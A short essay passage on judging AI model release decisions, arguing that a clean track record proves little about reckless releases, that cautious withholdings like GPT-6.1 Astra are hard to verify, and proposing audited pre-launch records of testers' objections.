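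A release that causes no disaster may still have been a bad decision. If each reckless release has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, a developer has about a 60% chance of making ten such releases without a catastrophe (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so its good record would be a poor argument for making an eleventh.

Cautious decisions are just as hard to check by their results. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been harmless in practice, nobody outside OpenAI would know, because the public never used it. Some people suspect that companies announce such decisions to make their products seem more powerful. Jackson finds this explanation inadequate, since many people working on AI genuinely believe it is dangerous and investors seemed to react badly to safety concerns. Still, nobody can tell from the announcement alone whether the decision was necessary.

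A more useful record would cover every major release, including those that nobody outside the company questioned. For each one, the developer could write down before launch who objected, what evidence they gave and why the company overruled or accepted the objection. An outside auditor could hold the confidential parts and later report how often the objections proved right. With enough cases, developers would know much better how seriously to take a tester who says that something feels off.
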